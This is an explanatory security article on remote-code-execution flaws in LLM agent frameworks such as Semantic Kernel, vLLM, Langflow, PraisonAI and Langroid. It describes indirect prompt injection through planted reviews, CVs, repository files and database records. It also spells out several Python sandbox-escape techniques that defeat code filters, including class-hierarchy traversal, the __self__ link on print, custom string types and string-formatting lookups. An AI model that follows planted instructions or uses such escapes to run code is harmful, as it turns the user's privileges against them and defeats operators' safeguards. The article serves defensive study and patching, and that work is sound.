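# Remote-code-execution flaws in LLM agent frameworks and why they recur

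## How agent frameworks turn text into actions

An agent framework is software that sends text to a large language model, checks the model's replies for requests to use a tool, and carries out those requests. LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel are well-known examples. Developers need them because a model on its own only produces text, so another program has to search the database, edit the file or run the script. That program usually has permissions such as a database login, write access to a disk, and sometimes a command shell.

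Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found flaws in these frameworks that allow remote code execution (RCE), which lets an attacker elsewhere run code of their choice on a machine. That code can do whatever the hijacked program could do. The mistakes behind these flaws are mostly old ones. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of agents that people install on their own computers and describes their weaknesses as "ordinary software faults". It argues that these faults differ from the same bugs elsewhere in the authority the agents have.

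### One request, start to finish

Microsoft built a small hotel-finder agent in 2026 to demonstrate a flaw in Semantic Kernel, and its harmless use makes a good specimen. A user types "Find hotels in Paris". What follows is the standard loop that OpenAI's *Function calling* guide sets out for developers:

1. The framework assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's sentence, the earlier conversation and any documents the framework has retrieved. Here there is one tool, `search_hotels`, which takes one argument, `city`.
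2. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and gives its arguments: `search_hotels`, with `city` set to "Paris".
3. The framework parses that output, looks up the function and runs it.
4. The framework adds the result, a list of hotels, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model writes an answer for the user, or emits another tool call, and the loop goes round again.

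The model only produces text in this loop, and the application carries out the actions at step 3. Larger agents have more components around the same loop. Zhang and colleagues list a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a loader for add-on skills, a component that writes to long-term memory and a gate that checks permissions. In the local agents they studied, all of these components run with the agent's full privileges, so no internal boundary contains a mistake in any of them.

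### Where untrusted text enters, and where it does harm

Security analysts trace flaws like these from a source, where untrusted data enters a program, to a sink, an operation where that data can do harm.

Text enters the prompt from the user's message, retrieved documents and the tool results at step 4. Tool results are easy to overlook because the agent itself requested them, but a harmless lookup can return a web page, an email or a hotel review, which is then added to the prompt alongside the developer's instructions. If text from any of these sources contains instructions that change what the model does, this is called prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a page, file or message written by someone other than the user.

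The sinks are all operations that agents have good reasons to perform.

| Operation | Ordinary use in an agent | How it can end in an attacker's code running |
|---|---|---|
| Code evaluation | Working out a formula, filtering records | The interpreter runs whatever program the text contains |
| Shell command | Calling a command-line program | The shell reads part of an argument as a further command |
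| File write | Saving a report or a download | The file lands where another program will later run it |
| Database query | Looking up a customer or an order | The text rewrites the query, and some databases can also run code |
| Object loading (deserialization) | Rebuilding saved program objects from stored data | Rebuilding the object calls functions that the data names |
| Process launch | Starting a local tool server | The attacker picks the program or its options |

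Even a place name can turn from an argument into code. Suppose a developer writes the hotel search so that it pastes the city between quotation marks in a line of Python and then evaluates the line. The search works for Paris but crashes for L'Aquila, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and Python parses the rest of the name as code. An attacker who carefully chose the characters after the apostrophe could do much more than crash the search. Semantic Kernel's default search filter pasted text into code in this way.

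The model writes the `city` argument, but everything in the prompt can influence what it writes, including text from strangers. Suppose a hotel review tells any AI reading it to search for Lyon whenever a guest mentions Paris. If the model follows that instruction, `search_hotels` receives a city chosen by a reviewer who never touched the system. Lyon is harmless, but the reviewer could have asked for any other string. Microsoft concludes that developers must treat every tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. Its researchers say the model is working as designed when it translates language into tool calls this way, and they put the fault in the code that trusts the result.

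Checking the format of a tool call does not remove the problem. OpenAI's strict mode ensures that a call matches the developer's schema, with the right fields and types. But "Paris", "L'Aquila" and a hostile program are all strings, so a string field accepts all three. A developer can restrict a field further by listing its valid values in the schema when there are only a few, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, but this is rarely possible for search queries or file names.

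*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends treating the model as any other user and validating what it sends to backend functions. Its first example is model output passed directly to a shell or a function such as `exec` or `eval`, which allows remote code execution.

### Two attackers

Flaws in agent frameworks are open to two quite different kinds of attacker, and a defence against one can be useless against the other.

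Some attackers can reach the framework's own server over a network. Frameworks often include a server so that developers can build agents in a browser or call them from other programs. If one of the server's endpoints calls a function that runs code, and the server does not check who is calling, an attacker can run code by sending a request. This can happen without a model, so the attacker does not need to manipulate a model's output. Langflow, a visual builder for agent workflows, had flaws of this kind. Zhang and colleagues classify missing caller checks separately from mishandled model output because auditors have to look for them where requests enter, before any tool runs.

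The other attacker has no access to the system and can only plant text that the model will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. There the recruiter wastes an interview slot, but if the model has access to a tool that runs code, the same trick can give the attacker control of a computer.

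*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an attack demonstrated by security researchers at Snyk Labs. The target was a server that ran commands for Amazon's cloud and assembled them unsafely. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tool servers, some of which run as local processes on the user's machine. An outsider often cannot reach such a server over the network but can hide an instruction in a file in a code repository. A developer later brings the file into a coding assistant's context and asks for something routine, such as a list of storage buckets. The model follows the hidden instruction and adds an extra command to its tool call, and the server runs both commands.

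A password on that server would not have stopped the request, because the developer's own assistant sent it in the developer's session and with the developer's rights.

Someone who types hostile instructions into a public chat window is more like an attacker who plants text for the model to read than one who attacks over the network, because the instructions still have to pass through the model. But the chat user can see the replies and try again, while someone who plants a review has to wait for another user to ask a question that leads the model to it.

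Planted text also works only if the model follows it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant with a tool that would fetch any web address, and tried five attack scenarios on it with seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models. The researchers made the application vulnerable on purpose, and the attacks aimed at forged web requests rather than code execution, so the experiment doesn't show how often attacks on real agents would succeed. It does suggest that changing the model changes an attacker's chance of success but doesn't remove the vulnerability.

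### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have dealt with a similar flaw, called SQL injection. SQL is the language of database queries, and many early websites inserted whatever a visitor typed into a form directly into the text of a query. A visitor who typed SQL could therefore get the database to execute it. The name L'Aquila would break such a query for the same reason it breaks the hotel search. David C traces the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, and reports that it is now rare in websites, after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. The lasting fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with gaps and sends the values for the gaps separately, and the database engine never interprets a value as an instruction.

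David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, despite their similarity, because the comparison leads experienced people to expect the same kind of fix. Engineers can keep a database's instructions separate from its data, but a language model receives both as a single run of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text. Developers can make injection harder by marking off retrieved documents with tags or training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, but neither method guarantees prevention. David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf, and calls it "inherently confusable". The practical advice is therefore to limit what the model can trigger. David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model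 reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

All of this applies to the model but not to the framework, because an attack by planted text has to succeed at two steps. First, the text has to sway the model, and there is no equivalent of a parameterised query to prevent that. Then the model's output has to reach an interpreter that will run it, and established defences still work there. If the hotel search only compares each hotel's city with the value it receives, without building any Python code, a misled model can at worst use that argument to search for hotels in the wrong city. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian similarly conclude that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already weak, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

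Practitioners worry far more about prompt injection than about the interpreter that runs the model's output. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection is first and improper output handling is last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection would not make the list on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would look the same if successful attacks were uncommon.

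The comparison with SQL also fails because ordinary websites never needed their visitors to write SQL, whereas many agents need the model to write programs for tasks users give them, such as analysing a spreadsheet or fixing a bug. OpenAI's guide includes a sample tool whose entire description is "Executes arbitrary Python code." The argument to such a tool is itself code, with no separate data to isolate, so quoting and parameterisation cannot help. The developer can only control who can request execution and restrict what the code can reach when it runs.

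### CVE, CVSS and KEV

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a unique number for a publicly known vulnerability. The flaw in the Amazon tool server, for example, is CVE-2025-5277. Software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can sign up to assign these numbers, so a framework's maker may number and describe its own flaws.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and in its current versions a score of 9.0 or more counts as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NIST's own scores cover only the innate characteristics of a flaw, so a flaw gets the same score on a server open to the internet as on an isolated laptop. If a published vulnerability comes with no details, NIST's analysts assume the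 worst and give it 10.0. A flaw may also have two scores, one from the body that submitted it and one from NIST. This should become less common, because NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely add a score where the submitter had supplied one, after CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. For a recent flaw in an agent framework, the only score on record may well be the submitter's.

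The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as a vendor's update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, as do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to be attacked. Scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not count. A listing therefore shows that someone tried to use the flaw in a real attack, but does not show that the attack harmed anyone. Absence from the catalog is even weaker evidence, because a flaw that attackers are using is not listed until it has a clear remedy.

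A KEV listing used to be enough to set a patching deadline for US federal agencies. Under a directive CISA (2026) issued in June, the deadline now depends on whether the flaw is listed, whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. An RCE flaw in an internet-facing agent server can meet all four criteria.

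## Model output evaluated as program code

The shortest route from a prompt to running an attacker's code is for the framework to pass the model's output directly to Python's `eval` or `exec`, or to a database engine that can start programs. `eval` computes the value of one expression, such as `2 + 3`, while `exec` runs a whole program. Unless the developer restricts these functions, code in the output can do anything the surrounding program can do.

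Some developers used these functions as a shortcut for tasks that didn't require running generated code, such as checking whether a hotel is in Paris. They can fix the flaw by removing the call. Others built components specifically to run code the model writes, and those components can't work without the call.

### LangChain in 2023

By early 2023, LangChain included LLMMathChain, a component for answering arithmetic questions, which language models of the time often got wrong. The model translated the question into an expression, and Python calculated the answer. According to *CVE-2023-29374*, a page by the cloud security company Wiz, the component evaluated those expressions with `exec`, which accepts any Python program. Nothing checked that the model had written arithmetic, so anyone who could submit a question could try to get the model to write a different program, which the component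 would then run.

GitLab's advisory *CVE-2023-29374*, dated April 2023, covers LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. Wiz lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

PALChain took its name from "program-aided language models", a technique in which the model solves a word problem by writing a short Python program instead of reasoning in prose. PALChain also passed this program to `exec` without adequate restrictions. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) followed in July. The security company Snyk traced the flaw to `from_math_prompt()` "or others" and listed 0.0.236 as the first fixed version in *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.236)* (2023).

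Two more CVE numbers for PALChain appeared in August. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) concerns `from_math_prompt()` again, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) also covers a related function for puzzles about coloured objects. All three PALChain entries link to the same two code changes, so counting CVE numbers would include this weakness three times.

LangChain's developers later had LLMMathChain pass its expressions to NumExpr, a library for numerical formulas, and moved PALChain into a separate package for experimental components. They could replace LLMMathChain's general-purpose interpreter with a narrower one because it needed only arithmetic, but PALChain could not work without an interpreter for programs.

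### Semantic Kernel's hotel search

Semantic Kernel used an interpreter to search for hotels by city, a task that doesn't need one. Its developers knew this was risky enough to add a check. The flaw CVE-2026-26030 shows how such a check can fail.

The demonstration agent stored its hotel records in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store. A vector store saves each record with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the record's meaning, so that a program can find records similar to a query. When the model called `search_hotels`, a filter selected the hotels in the right city, and the store then ranked them by similarity. The dangerous code was in the filter, and the similarity search played no part in the attack.

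Earlier versions of the library let developers build filters from structured conditions such as `equal_to`. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) announced a redesign in version 1.34, which replaced them with lambdas, Python's short unnamed functions. A filter for Paris became:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

Here `x` is a hotel record, and the function returns true if the record's city is Paris. This is convenient and harmless when a developer types it into a program. But in an agent, the model supplies the city while the program is running, so the framework had to create the function then. It wrote the function as text, placed the model's value between the quotation marks, and passed the text to `eval`.

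The developer of a search agent might never have seen this happen, because it was the default. The library code from Microsoft (2025) builds a filter this way for every search parameter except the query, the number of results to return, the number to skip and a switch for the total count. A developer who let the model search by city and neighbourhood therefore gave it two places to insert text into code. Any value containing a quotation mark, such as L'Aquila, could break out of the string.

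Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated this. Before evaluating a filter, they parsed it into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree representation of a program that other code can inspect without running it. Microsoft describes three protections:

1. The validator accepted only a lambda expression. This excluded import statements, class definitions and other full blocks of code.
2. It searched the tree for forbidden names and attributes, including `eval`, `exec` and `open`, and rejected the filter if it found one.
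3. If the filter passed, Python evaluated it without access to the usual built-in functions, so that a hostile expression would have little to call.

All of this was an in-process filter. The approved code ran in the same process as the application, with no separate operating-system boundary around it.

The researchers bypassed the protections with a single prompt, which opened the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent. Researchers customarily open a calculator as a harmless way to show that an attacker could have started another program. Microsoft gives four reasons why the protections failed.

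The exploit used four names that were missing from the list of forbidden names, including some involved in loading a module and running a shell command. Adding those four would have stopped this exploit, but Python offers many ways to reach the same operation, and the developers would have had to think of all of them.

The check confirmed only that the filter expression was a lambda. The exploit passed this check by putting hostile code in the body of a valid lambda. Because a lambda can contain function calls and long chains of expressions, requiring one does little to restrict what the code can do.

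Removing the built-in functions didn't help either, because the exploit never called one directly. Python objects link to their classes, and classes link to other classes. The restricted environment left these links in place, so a program could start with an ordinary value and follow them to the code that loads modules.

Finally, the validator checked plain names and attributes written with a dot, but not lookups written with square brackets. Python code can use brackets to refer to some of the same things, so an attacker could have hidden even a forbidden name there. The demonstrated exploit didn't use this gap, so a patch aimed only at that exploit could have left it in place.

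#### What an attacker needed

Microsoft lists two conditions for exploitation. The attacker had to be able to influence the agent's input through prompt injection, and the agent had to use the Search Plugin with the in-memory vector store and its default filter settings. Many agents meet the first condition, but agents that search a different kind of store or never expose this search to the model don't meet the second.

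GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), published on February 19, advises anyone who cannot upgrade to avoid the in-memory store in production. It rates the flaw 9.9. The rating is based on an attacker who has a low-level account and needs no action from another user. That description fits someone chatting directly with the hotel agent better than someone who plants a hostile review.

#### The repair in version 1.39.4

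The fix that Microsoft describes has four layers. Most of them allow only what a filter needs, whereas the old validator allowed anything that wasn't on a list of dangerous things.

| Layer | What it permits or blocks |
|---|---|
| Types of syntax | Permits only safe constructs such as comparisons, true-or-false logic, arithmetic and literal values |
| Function calls | Permits calls only to functions on an approved list |
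| Attributes | Blocks attributes that lead from an object into Python's class hierarchy |
| Plain names | Permits only the lambda's own parameter, such as `x` |

The attribute layer is still a blocklist, because filters need attributes such as `x.city` and the validator cannot forbid all attribute access. The other layers make the list less critical than it was before, since an attacker who finds an attribute the list omits must still build an exploit from permitted syntax and approved function calls.

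The four layers probably arrived in stages, although Microsoft presents them as one repair. Release notes collected by NewReleases show that version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which most likely means it replaced a blocklist with an allowlist. Yet GitLab counts every version before 1.39.4 as vulnerable, and describes the change in that release as blocking dangerous attribute names. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, a security vendor's analysis, also finds that the final patch added a set of blocked attributes. If the allowlist did come first, it alone was not enough to fix the flaw.

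None of the four layers changes how the city name is inserted into the code, but Microsoft has changed that too. In a copy of the library code stored in April 2026, the value passes through Python's `repr` function before it is inserted. For an ordinary string, `repr` produces a valid Python literal, quoting or escaping as needed, so a name like L'Aquila remains a string even if an attacker adds more apostrophes. This change addresses the original mistake more directly than any of the four layers, but the write-up describing them doesn't mention it.

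The patched Semantic Kernel library still evaluates code to compare two cities. In October 2026, Microsoft announced that it had ported the library's Python vector stores to its newer Agent Framework rather than building new ones. Developers who move an agent to that framework should check how it handles filters that depend on model output.

An attacker may also have got in before the upgrade. Microsoft advises operators to examine the period between installing a vulnerable version and installing 1.39.4. The useful evidence is on the host: unexpected programs started by the agent's process, new outbound connections, or files that would let an intruder return. An operator who finds such activity should treat the host as compromised and replace any credentials the agent could use.

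### vLLM's tool-call parser

Semantic Kernel evaluated the model's text as code when a tool ran. A flaw in vLLM allowed this earlier, while the model's tool call was still being parsed.

vLLM is server software for running language models. It is not a full agent framework, but it can do one of the framework's jobs by parsing a model's raw reply into a structured tool call. Different models write tool calls in different formats, so vLLM has different parsers. The vulnerable one was for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba.

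The parser received every argument as text and had to determine its type. The text `42`, for instance, could be a number or part of a street address. The tool's definition normally specifies the type. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141*, if a value had no standard type and was not valid JSON, a common text format for structured data, the parser called `eval` on it.

The parser only had to convert values, so it never needed to run a program. Python has a narrower function, `ast.literal_eval`, that accepts literal values such as numbers, strings and lists but rejects function calls. The parser should have applied a similar restriction or left unrecognised values as text.

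OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, gives the conditions for reaching `eval`: the operator had enabled tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and a parameter's type in the request was missing or unrecognised. Applications commonly send their tool definitions with the prompt, so an attacker with access to the server could meet the last condition by leaving out the type, then ask the model to supply a chosen argument.

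vLLM's advisory (2025) says any authenticated user could exploit the flaw by getting the model to pass code as an argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* says the flaw was not rated critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* lists a severity score of 8.8. But requiring a login gives little protection when a server has many users, or when an application with valid credentials forwards messages from the public.

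The tool named in the call could be harmless and did not have to run, because the parser evaluated the argument first. Asking a person to approve each tool call would not have helped if the request came after parsing. The attacker's code ran on the machine serving the model, which might be separate from the one running the agent.

Developers merged the parser in July 2025, and vLLM disclosed and patched the flaw on August 20, according to Wiz. Versions from 0.10.0 up to, but not including, 0.10.1.1 were vulnerable.

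Databases classify these closely related mistakes differently. vLLM calls its flaw unsafe deserialization because the parser turned text back into a value. GitLab classifies the Semantic Kernel flaw as code injection, while Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists it as an exposed dangerous method. A search for only code injection could miss cases in which model output reached `eval`.

### Agents built to run the model's code

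Replacing `eval` with a parser for simple values would fix the flaw in vLLM, but an agent that analyses data by writing Python needs to run code. The developer of such an agent has to decide whether to enable that feature and what the generated program may access.

#### Langflow's CSV Agent

Langflow's CSV Agent can answer questions about a CSV file and summarise or manipulate its data. The user connects a chat input, the agent and a chat output on the screen, then chooses a model and gives the file's location.

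The CSV Agent relied on LangChain to do this. LangChain's function for creating such an agent has a setting called `allow_dangerous_code`. When it is true, LangChain gives the model a tool that runs Python. Langflow's developers hardcoded the setting to true. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-376* (2026) reports that users could not turn it off through the interface or an environment variable.

In CVE-2026-27966, the source was any text that could influence the model, including an ordinary chat message. The sink was LangChain's Python tool, which ran code on the Langflow server without the attacker having to escape from a string or defeat a validator. LangChain's setting was supposed to offer a choice about whether to accept this danger, but Langflow's developers accepted it for all of their users, who might reasonably have thought they were adding a spreadsheet reader to a chatbot.

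INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 1.8.0 as the fixed version and 9.8 as the severity score. The OSV advisory recommends making the setting false by default or removing it, with a switch that is off by default if users need the feature. That would protect people who never wanted model-written Python running on their servers. Users who turned the feature on would still face the same risk, because the setting controls whether code can run but doesn't isolate it.

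#### PraisonAI's CodeAgent

PraisonAI is a framework for building teams of agents. Its CodeAgent prompted the model for Python code and executed what it returned. The danger was easier to see than in a component named after spreadsheets, but CodeAgent had even less protection than Semantic Kernel's search filter.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61447* (2026), the execution function did not inspect the program's AST, restrict imports, or enforce a sandbox, which is meant to limit what running code can reach. An attacker who influenced the model through prompt injection could run code on the host and steal the secrets in its environment. Programs often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, so an attacker might gain access to other services without leaving anything behind on the host. The flaw scored 10, the maximum, under both CVSS versions that INCIBE reports.

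INCIBE lists versions before 1.6.78 as vulnerable, but its entry doesn't describe what the developers changed, so operators can't tell from the version number alone which kind of protection they now have. The three missing protections differ greatly in strength. AST inspection and import restrictions are language-level filters, and the Semantic Kernel case shows how code can get around them. A sandbox enforced by the operating system could still restrict a program that had passed those filters.

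The flaw was also late to appear in the CVE system. VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number, dates public disclosure to June 25 and publication of its record, *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 Remote Code Execution via CodeAgent* (2026), to July 11. An operator who relied only on CVE alerts would have learned of the flaw at least 16 days after attackers could have read about it.

#### Langroid's SQL agent

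The interpreter that runs model output can also be a database engine. In Langroid, another framework for language-model applications, the SQLChatAgent answers questions by having the model write database queries. Before version 0.63.0, it executed those queries without adequately restricting what kind of SQL the model could produce (CVE-2026-25879).

Most database queries only read or change records, but some database systems have commands that start programs. PostgreSQL's `COPY ... FROM PROGRAM` runs a program and loads its output into a table. If a model writes that command and the database account has permission to use it, the model can run code through an ordinary database feature. NVD's *CVE-2026-25879 Detail* also names a Microsoft SQL Server feature that runs shell commands and a MySQL privilege that gives access to files.

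The hostile instruction could come from the user or from data that the agent had already retrieved. Corgea's *Langroid has Prompt to SQL Injection, Leading to RCE*, a security company's copy of the advisory, explicitly includes the second, indirect route. For example, a company might store customer complaints in its database. An attacker submits a complaint with instructions for the model, and an employee later asks the agent to summarise recent complaints. The query that fetches them is harmless, but it brings the attacker's text into the prompt, and the model may follow those instructions when writing the next query.

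Parameterised queries would not prevent this, because SQLChatAgent lets the model write the whole query, not just the values in it. Running the agent in a container might not limit the damage either, because the program runs on the database host, which is often a different machine.

According to *CVE-2026-25879*, an entry in the security tracker for Debian Linux, the fix in version 0.63.0 parses each query and by default permits only `SELECT` statements, which retrieve data. It also checks for dangerous patterns specific to each database system. This second check is necessary because a `SELECT` statement can do harm by calling functions or, in MySQL, by writing its result to a file. Developers can turn the restrictions off if their agent needs to do more.

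Researchers have bypassed code filters in both Langroid and PraisonAI, so operators have good reason not to rely on the query check alone. The Langroid attack also required a database account with unusually powerful rights. An agent that only answers questions can use an account limited to reading the relevant tables. If the model then writes a command to start a program, the database will reject it.

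## Filters that inspect code or commands before running them

Developers whose agents have to run generated code often add a filter that inspects the code first and rejects anything that looks dangerous. Semantic Kernel's validator and tools in PraisonAI, Langroid and n8n, a platform for automating business workflows, all used this approach. Researchers bypassed the filters in all four. They also bypassed the repaired filters in PraisonAI, Langroid and n8n, in n8n's case within a day.

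### How a filter works, and why Python defeats it

Filters for generated Python usually work much as Semantic Kernel's validator did. They parse the code into an AST and reject it if the tree contains forbidden names or statements. If the code passes, they run it without most of Python's built-in functions, perhaps with safer substitutes for some of them.

All of this happens inside the language, so if the program reaches a function that deletes files, the operating system carries out the request as it would any other from the agent. The protection works only if the program has no route to such a function, and Python provides many such routes.

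The Semantic Kernel exploit followed the links between Python objects and their classes. The class from which all others inherit can also be used to list every class currently loaded. In a working application, that list often includes a class for starting other programs. Other routes start from a function, which links to the variables of the module that defined it, or from a caught error, which links to the function calls that were under way when it happened. Debuggers and testing tools rely on these links, so Python can't simply drop them.

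A program can also build a name while it runs. If a filter rejects any program that contains the word "open", a program that joins "op" to "en" still passes, because its syntax tree contains only the two separate pieces. The developer could add a check for joined text, but a program could instead reverse "nepo" or read the word from a spreadsheet column.

More generally, a filter can miss code that the interpreter will act on, because the filter's developer chooses which kinds of syntax to inspect and the interpreter handles all of them. Some instructions don't appear as instructions in the syntax tree. String formatting, for example, has its own small notation, which the parser treats as plain text and Python interprets later. An attacker needs to find only one construct that the filter and the interpreter treat differently.

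A perfect filter is impossible. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behaviour, such as opening a file, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. A filter that always gives an answer will therefore sometimes be wrong, and its developer can choose only which kind of error it makes. An allowlist rejects safe programs it doesn't recognise, while a blocklist lets through dangerous ones.

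A filter that allows only provably harmless code is fine for a calculator such as LLMMathChain, but it would refuse much of what an agent that analyses spreadsheets may need, such as loops, functions, text handling and one or two libraries. Developers of such agents are therefore tempted to write blocklists instead.

### PraisonAI's `execute_code`

PraisonAI's CodeAgent ran the model's programs with no filter. Another Python tool in the same project, `execute_code`, had several layers of filtering. Between April 1 and June 18, 2026, five advisories described ways to bypass them.

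The tool has two modes. Direct mode runs the code in the agent's own process. Sandbox mode, the default, starts a separate Python process, checks the program's AST and restricts the built-in functions. Despite the name, the operating system placed no special limits on the separate process, so a program that escaped these language-level filters could run commands on the host.

| Advisory date (2026) | Identifier | What the filter missed | First fixed version | CVSS |
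|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | CVE-2026-34938 | A custom string type that misreports its first character | praisonaiagents 1.5.90 | 10.0 |
| April 8 | CVE-2026-39888 | Links from a caught error to the surrounding program | praisonaiagents 1.5.115 | 9.9 |
| April 10 | CVE-2026-40158 | Attribute names supplied as text | PraisonAI 4.5.128 | 8.6 |
| May 29 | CVE-2026-47392 | A link from `print` to all the built-in functions | PraisonAI 4.6.40 | 9.9 |
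| June 18 | CVE-2026-57120 | Attribute lookups inside string formatting | praisonaiagents 1.6.59 | 6.5 |

The project publishes two packages with different version numbers, PraisonAI and the library praisonaiagents. Rapid7, a security company, matches PraisonAI 4.6.40 to praisonaiagents 1.6.40, so PraisonAI 4.5.128 probably corresponds to praisonaiagents 1.5.128.

#### April: three escapes in ten days

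Python's `getattr` function fetches an attribute whose name the program supplies as text. PraisonAI replaced it with a safer version that refused names starting with an underscore, because Python's internal attributes start that way. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-484* (2026), the replacement tested each name by calling the name's own `startswith` method. Python lets a program define new kinds of string, and an attacker defined one whose `startswith` method always returned false. The replacement accepted it because a custom string still counts as a string. The attacker could then follow Python's internal attributes to a class that starts other programs.

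GitLab's *CVE-2026-34938* (2026) gives this flaw the maximum severity score. The tool was supposed to ask a person for approval before running anything, but OSV lists three of PraisonAI's own launch scripts that turned on automatic approval by default. In those deployments, a planted instruction could trigger the tool without anyone noticing.

Another flaw followed a week later. The project's two modes had separate blocklists. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39888* (2026), the list for direct mode had more than 30 attributes, while the list for sandbox mode had only 11 of those. Four of the missing attributes together let a program escape the sandbox. The program could cause an error, catch it, and follow the record of function calls back to the code that had set up the restricted environment, which still had the full set of built-in functions. The developers had already blocked all four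 attributes in direct mode, but users were less likely to run that mode.

In direct mode, the filter checked the longer list only against names written after a dot, which the parser records as attributes. Python also has a built-in method that accepts an attribute's name as text, which the parser records as a constant. NVD's *CVE-2026-40158 Detail* states that the filter never compared such constants with its list. An attacker could therefore use any name on the list, however long the list was, by passing it as text.

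OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2898* (2026) gives this third flaw a score of 8.6, lower than the other two. The score is lower because the attack is rated as local and as requiring some action by a user. Once running, the code could do just as much damage as in the other two cases.

#### May: an escape that survived all three patches

By late May, the filter also rejected certain function calls and searched text constants for forbidden names. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-463* (2026) describes an escape that began with `print`. The restricted environment contained Python's real `print`, which, like other built-in functions of its kind, has a `__self__` attribute that leads to the module it came from. The blocklist did not include `__self__`, so code could use it to reach that module, which contains all the built-in functions, including those the environment was meant to withhold.

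The attacker still had to get a dangerous function out of the module, and three more gaps in the filter made this possible. The filter didn't block `vars`, which lists a module's contents. It checked functions called by a plain name, but not those called as attributes or taken from a dictionary. And it checked each text constant separately, so a program could join harmless ones into a forbidden name. The exploit for the April 1 flaw had already used this trick, assembling names from single characters.

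GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) classifies the weakness as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. The OSV advisory suggests adding `__self__` to the list as an immediate fix, and the developers did so. The advisory also calls Python sandboxes based on such lists "fundamentally insecure" and recommends isolation by the operating system or a container instead.

#### June: a route around the whole list

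Python's string formatting inserts values into a template, so formatting `"{0.city}"` with a hotel record returns the hotel's city. Python looks up the attribute in the interpreter's C code, without calling PraisonAI's safer `getattr`. The lookup doesn't appear in the AST either, because the template is only text. Kai Aizen, a security researcher, used this to read blocklisted attributes, hiding their names by joining pieces of text. GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) dates the advisory to June 18, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61774 · Pypi · Praisonaiagents* links it to CVE-2026-57120.

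Adding more attributes to the list could not have helped, because formatting bypassed it. But Aizen's method could only read information, because formatting returns a description of an object, which a program can't use to call a function. The obvious way to get the object itself required an import, which the filter blocked. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3533* (2026) does not claim code execution, and estimates that the severity score would rise from 6.5 to about 8.8 if someone found a way to get the object.

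Aizen suggests three possible repairs. The developers could forbid formatting, which would break many harmless programs. They could supply a modified string type that blocks lookups of internal attributes. Or they could stop presenting sandbox mode as a security boundary and tell users to isolate the code by other means. Aizen writes that this last option matches what the separate process already provides.

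### Langroid's table agent

Langroid's TableChatAgent, like Langflow's CSV Agent, answers questions about a table. The model writes an expression for pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and the agent evaluates it. In May 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) warned that this exposed public-facing applications to code injection. Langroid's developers added warnings to the documentation and, in version 0.53.15, a filter that OSV describes as aimed at "the most common attack vectors".

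The filter lasted until February 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) identifies two mistakes in it, although allowing only approved table operations, as it did, sounds much safer than PraisonAI's blocklists. When a value failed a check, the checking function returned false instead of raising the error that should have stopped the evaluation. The filter also left Python's internal attributes unrestricted, so an expression could follow them from the table to `eval`.

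The attack then used the approved operations. One can add text to a table's column names, and another can apply a supplied function to names. If the function is `eval` and the names contain code, Python runs the code. An allowlist of operations is therefore unsafe if any operation on it accepts a dangerous argument. Version 0.59.32 fixed the flaw, which GitLab scores at 9.6.

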